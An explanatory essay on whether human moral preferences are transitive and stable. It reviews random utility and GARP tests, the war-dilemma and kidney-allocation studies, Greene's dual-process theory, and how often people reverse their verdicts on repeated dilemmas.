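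Suppose that Ruth has three rankings, each in force a third of the time: A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. A is above B in two of the rankings, B is above C in two, and A is above C in only one, so she makes those choices with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The sum in the triangle inequality is exactly 1, the maximum allowed, so she fits the random utility model. But her more frequent answers form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so she fails the weak utility model even though none of her rankings is cyclic. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with occasions in place of voters. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of treating a failure of weak stochastic transitivity as proof of intransitive preferences.

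Counting cycles would not distinguish these two versions of Ruth, because each would produce a cycle about a third of the time if her answers to the three questions were independent.

The table compares these patterns with some others, using a 10 percent ceiling for the stricter version.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | At most 10 percent errors | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
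| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that choices can fit either the weak utility model or the random utility model without fitting the other.

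### How hard the tests are to pass

With three options, both tests are easy to pass. Even if Ruth's three choice probabilities were picked at random, she would probably pass either one. Each combination of the three probabilities is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Cutting each side in half divides the cube into eight equal blocks. Six blocks match the six rankings and two match the two possible cycles, so the weak utility model allows 3/4 of all combinations. Each of the two triangle inequalities removes a corner with 1/6 of the cube's volume, so the random utility model allows 2/3.

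The models also share 5/8 of the cube, and only 1/6 of all patterns fit one model but not the other. Most people who fit one will therefore fit both, so their answers will provide little evidence about which model is right.

More options make the tests harder to pass. With five, the weak utility model allows 120 of the 1,024 blocks, or about 12 percent of patterns. The random utility model allows only 5 percent, according to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022), a study of people with brain injuries. A 10 percent ceiling on errors is stricter still, allowing only 0.6 percent of patterns even with three options.

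Researchers also have to allow for chance, because a few repeats give only rough estimates of the probabilities. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky, people chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. He concluded that some participants had intransitive preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed his data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that cited Tversky's paper as showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis again favored Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include the random utility model in its comparison.

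Real people can fail these tests. Brown and colleagues reanalyzed the choices of 30 people who had each compared five lotteries in the same way. An earlier analysis had used a simple numerical index to classify 18 of them as intransitive. For each person, Brown and colleagues compared each model with an alternative that allowed any choice probabilities. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. The weak utility model came out best for eight people and the random utility model for six. For seven others, the best model was either one that permits cycles or the unrestricted alternative, and the evidence for the remaining nine was unclear. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, also find that many people's choices between gambles violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

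If a person's answers fall well inside the range that a model allows, the model's Bayes factor is higher the narrower that range is. With five options, the highest possible Bayes factor against the unrestricted alternative is 1,024 divided by 120, or 8.53, for the weak utility model and about 20 for the random utility model. The highest among Brown and colleagues' participants were 8.53 and 19.54.

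### The test on moral judgments

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2025) applies these methods to moral choices. The chaotic response to COVID-19, political polarization and misinformation prompted the study's question of whether many people judge moral matters irrationally. The paper describes its method as the "first mathematically correct test" of whether moral preferences are transitive.

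The researchers compared the choices of 28 people with the weak utility model, a version of it that severely limits errors, and the random utility model. Every participant's choices were consistent with the weak utility and random utility models, but the low-error version performed poorly. Bayesian model selection favored the random utility model, and the researchers concluded that people's moral preferences are uncertain but transitive.

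The low-error version was easy to refute, which makes its failure informative. That failure counts against the idea that participants had fixed rankings and occasionally made mistakes. The kidney experiment also counts against this idea, because its participants almost never took back a choice when they could.

All 28 participants fit the random utility model, which is also evidence against widespread cyclic values. If their choice probabilities had been scattered at random over all possible patterns, then even with only three options, the chance of all 28 fitting the model would be (2/3)<sup>28</sup>, or about one in 85,000.

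However, a person's answers count as consistent with a model unless they depart from it by more than chance could explain. For the version of Ruth with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a standard test with 20 repeats of each question would detect the violation of the triangle inequality only about 40 percent of the time. The test would be very unlikely to miss all of 28 people like her, but if there were only one or two, it could easily miss them.

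A random sample of 28 could also miss people with cyclic moral values. Even if one person in ten had such values, the sample would include none of them about 5 percent of the time. Huang (2024), in *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, a dissertation that Regenwetter supervised, reports more cautiously that human moral preferences "largely satisfy transitivity."

Whether someone's choices form a cycle also depends on the options offered. Tversky selected his gambles because he expected them to produce cycles, and philosophers designed the series from one death to a billion headaches for the same purpose. Someone could rank other moral options transitively and still give cyclic answers about a series like this one.

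### Why the better-fitting model may not describe the mind

When everyone's answers fit both broad models, the Bayesian comparison depends partly on how many patterns each model allows. With five options, answers well inside both ranges would favor the random utility model by about 20 to 8.5. This advantage is legitimate because the random utility model rules out more patterns. But the model predicts only choice probabilities, and quite different mental processes can produce the same probabilities.

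Suppose a participant has no view about any of the patients and tosses a coin for every question. Every choice probability is then 1/2, and the sum in each triangle inequality is also 1/2, well below the limit of 1. The coin tosser therefore fits the random utility model, as if all the rankings were equally likely. The weak utility model does worse because the more frequent answers will often form a cycle by chance. A person with no moral preferences could thus provide strong evidence for "uncertain, but transitive, moral preferences." There is no reason to think the 28 participants tossed coins. But how far their answers rule out something similar depends on how strongly each person leaned one way on each pair, and the model's fit alone does not show this.

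Errors can also hide a real cycle. Suppose Ruth firmly ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, but makes errors 40 percent of the time. She then chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.4. She satisfies the triangle inequality, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. If she made errors a third of the time, her probabilities would be 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the same as those of someone who alternates equally among three transitive rankings. We could not tell the two people apart from their choice probabilities alone, however many times they repeated the choices.

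In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticizes Regenwetter and colleagues for relying on the probability of each choice separately instead of on which answers occur together. In an extreme case, Ruth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half her days, and reverses all three preferences on the other half. Each of her choice probabilities is 1/2, so she passes both broad tests, even though her answers form a cycle every day. Comparing her three answers within each day would reveal the cycle.

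Regenwetter and colleagues have a practical reason for using separate probabilities. It takes 1,023 numbers to describe how often each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers about five options occurs, far too many to estimate from a realistic experiment. If the answers are independent, ten numbers are enough. Researchers try to justify that assumption by separating related questions with unrelated ones. The assumption is doubtful if a person's values shift from day to day, because her answers to related questions should then shift together.

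A good fit also can't show that a person's values vary at all. Suppose Ruth's values never change, and they give patient A a score of 10, B 9 and C 8. Each time she chooses, she estimates each score with a small random error and picks the patient with the higher estimate. Her estimates always put the patients in some transitive order, so her choices fit the random utility model perfectly. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every patient, her choices also fit the weak utility model.

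*Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* (Hess, Daly and Batley, 2018) makes a similar point about models of consumer and travel choices. They write that one can always imitate a model with fixed utilities and random behavior by adding a suitable random element to the utilities. "Always" is too strong, since the pattern 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 fits a fixed ranking but no random utility model. The claim holds if the errors lie in the estimates of each option separately, as in the bathroom scale example. Hess and colleagues also regard random utility as an "as if" description, which can predict choices correctly without describing how people make them.

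Comparing the two broad models is therefore different from comparing fixed and uncertain values, since choices that favor the random utility model could come from either. If her answers to related questions moved together from day to day, that would be better evidence of shifting priorities, because separate misjudgments in each comparison would not produce such a link. Even if her rankings do shift, that alone would not show that she is uncertain about what is right.

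### Unstable but transitive choices after brain damage

Yu and colleagues studied the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area at the lower middle of the front of the brain where activity rises with how much a person values an option. Earlier studies had found that people with damage to this area make more cyclic choices than others. The damage might prevent them from choosing by any ranking, or it might make their rankings less steady.

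Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles, all picked to be close in value. In each category, they compared all ten pairs of five items 15 times each. Most took part in two sessions, about eight days apart on average. Participants also compared every pair in a larger set of items once, so that the researchers could count cycles in the traditional way.

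About 9.9 percent of the choices made by patients with ventromedial damage were cyclic, compared with 5.7 percent for healthy participants, so the patients looked less rational by that traditional count. But when Yu and colleagues tested each of the 13 patients on each of the three categories, none of the 39 tests showed a significant violation of the random utility model. Healthy participants had five significant violations in 60 tests, four of them with gambles.

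The researchers also fitted a model of decision-making in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. The patients differed from the other groups only in having larger fluctuations. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences unstable but leaves them transitive.

This supports the case against counting cycles, since the group with the most cycles passed every test. It is weaker evidence that the patients' preferences were transitive "without exception," as Yu and colleagues put it, because erratic answers make the random utility test easier to pass. If Ruth's choice probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and she began answering half the questions by coin toss, the probabilities would become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55. The sum in the triangle inequality would fall from 1.2 to 0.85, and she would pass only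 because she had become less reliable. Some of the patients' answers were that variable. One patient chose the more popular of two artworks between 53 and 73 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

The decision model also makes it less clear that the patients' preferences themselves were unstable. It gives each person a single average ranking and attributes variation in their choices to random fluctuations while deciding, so the same choices can count as shifting preferences in one analysis and as a fixed ranking with noise in another.

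None of these choices was moral, and people may treat a choice between chocolate bars quite differently from a choice between patients. The comparison matters because in both studies, people's answers varied but stayed within the limits of random utility. In the moral study, the authors interpret this variability as uncertainty about moral preferences. In the other study, the patients' extra variability probably came from an injury, and there is no sign that they doubted what they valued more than other people did.

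## Consistency when moral values are traded off

Ruth must give the kidney to one patient or the other, but many moral decisions allow a compromise. A city with a fixed budget can pay for some shelter beds and some school meals, and the right mix may depend on what each costs. Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to test whether someone makes such trade-offs consistently, that is, whether the person's choices could all come from maximizing one ranking.

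### Two answers that no single ranking fits

Guzmán and colleagues applied GARP to moral judgment in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Their participants imagined that country A was certain to win a war against country B but could win it in different ways. Conventional fighting would kill soldiers on both sides. Bombing B's cities would kill civilians, but B would surrender sooner and fewer soldiers would die. Participants picked the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them, in scenarios with different numbers. Two of the scenarios offered these options:

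| First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 million soldiers die | 7 million soldiers die |
| 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers die | 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers die |
| 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers die | 2 million civilians die |
| 3 million civilians and 2 million soldiers die | |
| 4 million civilians die | |

Suppose that in the first scenario, Ruth chooses the deaths of 4 million civilians over the deaths of 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. In the second, she chooses this mixed option over the deaths of 2 million civilians. Either choice might seem reasonable alone. But the first implies that killing 4 million civilians is at least as right as the mixed option, and the second implies that the mixed option is at least as right as killing 2 million civilians. By transitivity, killing 4 million civilians is at least as right as killing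 2 million, which nobody who wants fewer deaths can accept.

In general, choosing X when Y is available reveals that the person considers X at least as right as Y. If something plainly better than Y was also available, such as the same outcome with fewer deaths, choosing X reveals that she considers X more right than Y. A person violates GARP if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that X is at least as right as Y, and another choice directly reveals that Y is more right than X. In Ruth's case, X is the death of 4 million civilians and Y is the mixed option. (Guzmán and colleagues ran the test on the numbers of people saved instead of the numbers killed, but Ruth's answers fail either way.)

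The test needs some assumption about what people want. Otherwise Ruth could excuse any set of answers by saying that all the options seem equally right to her. Guzmán and colleagues assume that participants always want more civilians and more soldiers to survive, and that each additional soldier saved is worth no more civilian lives than the one before. They acknowledge that someone who ranks the options transitively but doesn't meet these assumptions could still violate GARP. A violation is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a cycle in someone's preferences. The test also counts every answer as a true preference, so a single slip can cause a violation.

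### Altruism with a price

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the test to altruistic giving. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student, and varied the price of giving. In one question, students divided 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept or two points to the other student if given away. Each point was worth ten cents, and the researchers carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random.

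Most of the students answered eight such questions and the rest answered eleven. Only 18 of the 176 violated GARP, and for 14 of these, a tiny change in their answers would have removed the violations. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78 percent violated the axioms when given eight questions and 95 percent did when given eleven. Andreoni and Miller concluded that "altruism is rational," meaning that a stable ranking could have produced the students' choices.

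The rankings differed greatly among students. Forty students kept everything, 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. All three policies are consistent with GARP.

### Judgments about the war

In 2016, Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online and paid them a dollar each. Each participant judged the same 21 scenarios under two descriptions of the war. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were unwilling draftees. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Depending on the scenario, killing a civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers.

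Six of the 21 scenarios offered only two options: spare every civilian or save every soldier. The other 15 also allowed compromises. Under at least one description, 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

The table gives the baseline results. The highest possible number of violations was 152.

| Baseline description | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
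| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised at least once | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: responds only to incentives | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: chooses at random | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

The 71 percent figure slightly overstates consistency, because about three in ten participants chose the same extreme in all 21 baseline scenarios, and nobody who does that can violate GARP. According to Guzmán and colleagues, economists who take part in GARP studies know this, and some have admitted choosing the same extreme every time to avoid embarrassing violations. The 59 percent figure for compromisers is more informative, because people who compromise are much less likely to pass the test by accident.

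To simulate people who respond only to incentives, the researchers took the answer of a randomly chosen participant for each scenario. As a group, the simulated people therefore responded to the numbers exactly as the real participants did, but each one's 21 answers came from different people. The simulated people had a median of 45 violations, while the real participants had a median of zero, so most people's values must have varied much less within a session than they differed between people.

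This is also evidence against a person's ranking changing quickly. If Ruth's values shifted as much between questions as values differ between participants, she would do about as badly as the patchwork. Smaller shifts might not show up, because the options were in whole millions, so a slight change in her priorities would often leave her answer the same.

Compromisers also had fewer violations than simulated people who were perfectly consistent apart from one random mistake. The compromisers may still have wavered. The simulated mistake could replace an answer with a very different one, while a real person is more likely to hesitate between neighboring options, which should cause fewer violations.

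### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues explain these results with what they call a moral trade-off system. When moral intuitions conflict, one part of this system constructs a "rightness function," which scores every conceivable outcome by how right it is. A second part works out which outcomes are available, and a third selects the available outcome with the highest score. All this happens unconsciously, as in vision. The person is aware only that one option feels most right, and the function then fades from memory.

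To estimate the function for an average participant, they used the formula

*v* = α<sup>1/σ</sup>*c*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup>*s*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>,

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved and α is the weight on civilian lives. The other parameter, σ, measures how strongly judgments respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. It came out close to 2 under all three descriptions. With σ equal to 2, the formula simplifies to

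*v* = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*).

Because of the square roots, each additional survivor in a group adds less to the score than the one before. Saving some of each group therefore tends to score higher than saving all of one and none of the other.

The weight on civilian lives depended on who had been willing to take part in the war:

| Description | Weight on civilian lives (α) | Always spared every civilian | Always saved every soldier | Compromised at least once |
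|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 9% | 29% | 57% |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 14% | 17% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 36% | 10% | 47% |

A weight of 0.5 would mean caring equally about civilians and soldiers. If equal numbers of each group survive, one more civilian adds about as much to the score as two more soldiers at a weight of 0.80, 1.25 soldiers at 0.61, and one soldier at 0.49. At 0.80, the ratio is about two to one rather than four to one because the function takes square roots. If each civilian killed saves two soldiers, the score is highest with about two thirds of the soldiers saved when the civilians supported the war, 56 percent when neither group was willing, and a third when the soldiers volunteered.

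These weights are averages and may not describe any individual, since a group split between the two extremes could have the same average as a group whose members all compromise.

The researchers therefore also checked whether each person's judgments changed in a coherent direction. They counted an answer as incoherent if, for the same numbers, a participant spared more civilians who supported the war than civilians who opposed it, or saved more volunteers than draftees. Among all participants, 69 percent never gave an incoherent answer, compared with less than 1 percent of the simulated people who responded only to incentives. Participants who chose the same extreme throughout both descriptions could not give an incoherent answer. Among the other 1,378, 62 percent never gave one.

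This is good evidence that the participants understood the scenarios and were not answering carelessly, but weaker evidence about how much they cared about willingness before the study. They read in the instructions for the second description that only the attitude of the civilians or soldiers had changed, which may have suggested that their answers ought to change too. The standard of coherence is also partly a moral view, because it assumes that people who consented to a war have no stronger claim to protection than people who didn't. Someone who thinks a country owes its volunteers special gratitude might disagree.

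Guzmán and colleagues argue that people must build rightness functions on the spot, because most participants changed their answers between descriptions but were consistent within each. Among the participants whose answers changed, 49 percent had no GARP violations under either description. But a person with one lasting set of values could also answer this way. Someone who has always believed that people who choose to fight accept some of the risk will protect civilians more when the soldiers are volunteers. The experiment shows that people's judgments change with the circumstances, but it can't show whether they construct a new ranking each time or work one out from values they already hold.

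### Alarm bells and absolute demands

Dual-process theories explain inconsistent moral judgments as a conflict between two ways of thinking. The best known is the psychologist Joshua Greene's. Even a critique of it, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, calls it perhaps the most influential theory from research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing him triggers an emotional reaction against doing harm, while deliberate reasoning, which compares one death with five, favors pushing. People may give opposite answers to two versions of the problem with the same death toll because a detail, such as having to push the victim by hand, makes the emotional reaction stronger or weaker.

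Greene and Fiery Cushman added a bolder hypothesis in 2012. When people weigh ordinary desires, they can trade some of one for more of another. Cushman and Greene suggested that in a moral dilemma, the two processes produce "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences." People would then switch between the extremes, and no compromise would ever feel right. Cushman and Greene called this speculative and called for it to be tested.

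An ordinary trolley problem can't test whether people compromise between moral values, because they can only push the bystander or not. The war dilemma can, because it includes intermediate levels of bombing. If the ban on killing civilians is absolute, even a little bombing breaks it, and if reasoning requires the fewest deaths, only the heaviest bombing is acceptable. People who follow either rule should choose compromises only by accident, perhaps once or twice in 15 opportunities. But 85 percent of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and on average they compromised in 58 percent of their opportunities. They also chose their compromises consistently, which accidents would not explain.

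This is strong evidence against absolute demands, at least in this dilemma. It bears less on the rest of Greene's theory. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) divides the theory into two claims: that automatic processes produce judgments based on rules against harm, and that controlled reasoning produces judgments in favor of the greatest total benefit. Either could be true without the other. The war study tests neither directly, because it measured what people chose, not how they reached those choices. Its participants also judged what a country should do and did not imagine killing anyone by hand, which is the case most likely to trigger the automatic processes.

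### Greene's objection and the reply

Greene objected in a 2023 letter to the journal. His central point, stated in the title, was that the theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments." He also argued that the theory allows people to respond to changing numbers, and cited his earlier paper on how people combine emotional reactions with judgments about the total benefit.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded for the war study's team that Greene had missed their main point, that people's compromises also satisfied GARP. The simulated people who responded only to incentives compromised too, but with dozens of GARP violations. The team noted that the paper on integration measured how acceptable people found extreme options and never discussed compromises. It also didn't explain how the two processes could jointly produce a consistent series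 of answers.

The reply is a convincing criticism of the theory as Greene had stated it, but its title goes too far in claiming that no version of the dual-process model can explain the results. Suppose one process scores each option for how few civilians it kills and another for how many soldiers it saves. If Ruth adds the two scores with fixed weights and picks the option with the highest total, she will satisfy GARP. Together, the two processes would then amount to a rightness function. Such a theory would have to give up absolute demands, but it could keep the idea that emotion and reasoning provide the two scores.

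Greene has since revised the theory for other reasons. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that it was a mistake to describe one process as fast and the other as slow, but still holds that distinct mental systems produce competing responses to moral dilemmas.

### Whether a simple rule could pass

Guzmán and colleagues also claim that neither a rigid rule nor conscious reasoning could produce compromises that satisfy GARP. The 21 scenarios contain 29 different outcomes, so a participant who tried to avoid contradictions by reasoning might have to remember up to 435 comparisons.

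A participant who follows a suitable rule, however, doesn't need to remember anything. Suppose Ruth always kills half the civilians, rounding down to a whole number of millions. She will compromise in all 15 scenarios that allow it, and a single ranking of the outcomes fits all 21 of her answers, so she never violates GARP. The students who passed Andreoni and Miller's test by always dividing their money equally followed a similarly simple rule.

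Most participants can't have followed Ruth's rule, since they compromised less often and tended to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But other simple rules might fit their answers better. Their consistency is evidence that they traded the two values off in a steady way, but it leaves open whether an unconscious system made those trade-offs.

### Numbers, lists and everyday cases

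The war dilemma probably made consistency easier than it is in ordinary life. Participants weighed only two things, both measured in lives. The options appeared in order, from the most soldiers killed to the most civilians killed, so someone who wanted to bomb moderately could look for the middle of the list each time.

Guzmán and colleagues intend their theory to cover everyday conflicts as well. In one example, a man has caught too few fish to feed his children and sick brother, and his neighbor has some to spare but will give him only a few. He could steal none, some or all of the rest. He has to estimate for himself how much each choice would help his brother recover and how much it would harm his neighbor, and there is no obvious unit for measuring how wrong stealing is. He might give different answers on different days because his estimates changed, even if his values stayed the same.

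People may not think of such a decision as a trade-off. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real choices are seldom as clear-cut as the war study's death tolls, and that some involve values people hold sacred. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, adds that people resist making some comparisons openly because the comparisons feel taboo. The war study made its participants compare lives in every question. Someone who found the comparison offensive could choose to spare every civilian, but those answers would look the same as those of someone who gave soldiers' lives no weight.

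Andreoni and Miller describe other GARP experiments that give a rough idea of how much simplicity matters. Children from about sixth grade up were largely consistent when they chose between bags of chips and boxes of juice. In a study with eight goods and 20 sets of options, 30 to 50 percent of people violated the axiom, perhaps because eight goods are harder to weigh than two. But 41 percent of the compromisers in the war study's baseline also violated it at least once. Researchers would learn more by giving the same people moral problems with two values and with eight.

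### Fifteen minutes of consistency

Each participant in the war study answered all 42 questions in one session of about 15 minutes. A person can easily keep the same priorities for that long, even if she settled on them only when she read the first question. Passing GARP under one description shows that a single ranking could have guided her answers to those 21 questions, but not that she would give civilians the same weight next week or if the researchers asked in another way. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can reverse when the task changes.

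If Ruth's weight on civilian lives were 0.61 one week and 0.80 the next, she could pass the test perfectly both times. As with cycles, violations might appear only if a researcher combined her answers from the two weeks.

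## Changes in a person's answers over time

Several studies have tested whether people keep the same moral priorities beyond one session by asking them the same questions again days or weeks later. These studies count changes differently, so their headline percentages are easy to misread.

### How researchers count changes

Suppose Ruth picks patient A 90 percent of the time. Her response stability is 90 percent, and 10 percent of her answers depart from her usual one. A researcher who asks her only twice can only check whether the two answers differ. Ruth says A and then B 9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and B and then A equally often, so her two answers differ 18 percent of the time. In general, someone who picks A with probability *p* gives two different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). One study could therefore report 10 percent instability and another 18 percent reversals even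 if their participants wavered equally.

Response stability also depends on the number of repeats. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer has no usual answer, but one answer will normally come up more often by luck. Their response stability averages 62 percent over ten answers and 75 percent over two. With two answers, stability is 100 percent when they match and 50 percent when they differ, and each happens half the time.

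Psychologists often report the correlation between people's first and second ratings instead, which measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone's rating rose by one point, the correlation would be 1, even though some people would have gone from mild disapproval to mild approval. Many psychologists accept a correlation of 0.7 or more as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this threshold has no justification beyond convention.

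### The same dilemmas a week later

In their own study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save several people. They rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither." Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious. After another six to eight days, 241 of them rated the acts a third time.

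A reversal is a change that crosses the midpoint, so that the person first thinks someone should act and later thinks they should not, or vice versa.

| Act that causes one death | Reversed between first and second rounds | Reversed between second and third rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting poison gas into a room with one worker | 20% | 16% |
| Luring a shark toward one swimmer | 16% | 17% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 16% | 15% |
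| Smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 12% | 10% |
| Pushing a man in front of a runaway railroad car | 10% | 7% |
| Killing a patient for his organs | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 14% | 12% |

Most of these reversals were larger than a small shift across the midpoint. The average reversal in the first interval was 3.6 points out of a possible six. People also moved onto or off the midpoint in about 11 percent of cases.

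The correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66. An earlier team found the same correlation for a similar set of dilemmas and described its participants' judgments as "highly consistent." Yet some researchers use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians, and at these rates about one person in seven would get the opposite label a week later.

The reversals were spread across many participants rather than confined to a small group of unreliable people. Between the first two rounds, 46 percent of participants reversed none of their six verdicts, 33 percent reversed one and 16 percent reversed two. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, about 41 percent would have reversed none, which is close to the observed 46 percent.

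### Wavering or drift

If people's values drifted steadily, their answers should differ more after a year than after a week. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same dilemmas, compares answers to them with 127 people's answers to general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the type of statement, people reversed 13 to 20 percent of their answers over about two and a half years, and 10 to 15 percent over the following year. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas after one week.

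This suggests that most reversals come from variation that is already present within a week. But the comparison is loose because the people and the questions differed. People might waver less over general statements than over dilemmas, in which case a slow drift over the years could explain the rest of the reversals.

Luttrell and Togans (2021) analyzed five studies that followed people's attitudes toward 19 topics. Attitudes were steadier when people said they were based on morality, even after the researchers allowed for how certain people were and how important they thought the topic was, though the size of the effect varied by topic. This partly supports the common expectation that moral views last longer than others, but attitudes toward familiar topics may be steadier than verdicts on an unfamiliar dilemma.

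The third round of the dilemma study helps distinguish wavering from lasting change more directly. Suppose Ruth wavers with the same choice probability every time, and her first two answers differ. Her third answer is equally likely to match either one, whether she favors A slightly or strongly, so half of reversals should be followed by another. If she had changed her mind for good, a second reversal should be rare.

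People who had reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing it again that other people had. Since 12 percent of verdicts reversed in the second interval, this would mean that roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another, compared with about 9 percent of other verdicts. A third is well above what lasting changes would produce, but it is also below a half, so a minority of the changes may have lasted. The estimate is rough, because the published odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas. (The thesis puts the odds at nearly eight times, which would leave fewer lasting changes.)

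Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used two other methods to look for reasoned changes. They tested participants' open-mindedness, enjoyment of difficult thinking and habit of checking a first answer. Open-mindedness did not predict reversals, and the other two had weak effects in opposite directions. This is not strong evidence against reasoned change, since reflective people may have settled their views before the study began. The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Sixteen percent said they had, and they accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals. People are often wrong about why they judge as they do, but these answers suggest that most reversals had no reason the person could report.

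### Easy and hard choices between patients

The kidney experiment that resembles Ruth's case was the second of two by Boerstler and colleagues. They analyzed 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, excluding anyone who answered fewer than half the questions. Participants saw each of six repeated pairs of patients once per session in the first experiment and twice per session in the second, where they could judge the same pair up to 20 times.

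Each experiment had three easy pairs and three meant to be hard. In one easy pair from the second experiment, one patient would gain 20 years from the transplant and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain five years and had none. Response stability was about 99 percent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, it was between 90 and 95 percent in the first experiment and between 86 and 88 percent in the second. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

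People were somewhat less consistent about the hard kidney pairs than about the dilemmas when both are measured by how often two answers to the same question differed. For the dilemmas, an average of 14 percent of verdicts reversed. For the hard pairs, the reported 12 to 14 percent is how often people departed from their usual answer, which is a different measure. If every participant gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time, two answers to the same pair would differ 24 percent of the time. The actual rate was closer to 20 percent, because some people never wavered while others were close to an even split.

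Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. If it did, removing the quick answers should make the rest look more stable. In the second experiment, stability across all six pairs was 93.1 percent with every answer included and 92.1 percent among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the hard pairs, people also took longer when they went against their usual choice, which fits badly with haste. Difficulty is a more natural explanation for these slow answers than distraction, because the pattern appeared on the pairs that divided people.

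The number of facts to compare does not explain the changes in people's answers either. The patients differed in all five features in one easy pair as well as in the three hard pairs, yet answers to the easy pair were 99 percent stable.

### Close calls

A better explanation is that people waver when two patients seem to have nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. It gives each patient a score, found by adding up the patient's features with a weight on each. The difference between the scores determines the choice probability:

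ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = score of A − score of B.

Suppose Ruth gives a patient 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 1.2 points for looking after an elderly parent. Patient A, who would gain ten years and looks after a parent, scores 2.2. Patient B, who would gain twenty years, scores 2.0. The difference is 0.2, so Ruth picks A only 55 percent of the time. If A instead gained twenty years and B gained two, the scores would be 3.2 and 0.2, a difference of 3, and she would pick A 95 percent of the time.

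| Difference in score | Chance of picking the higher-scoring patient | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

The researchers estimated each participant's weights from their choices and used those weights to score the patients in the repeated pairs. On the hard pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave steadier answers, with a correlation of 0.43. The relationship remained after accounting for some participants being generally steadier than others.

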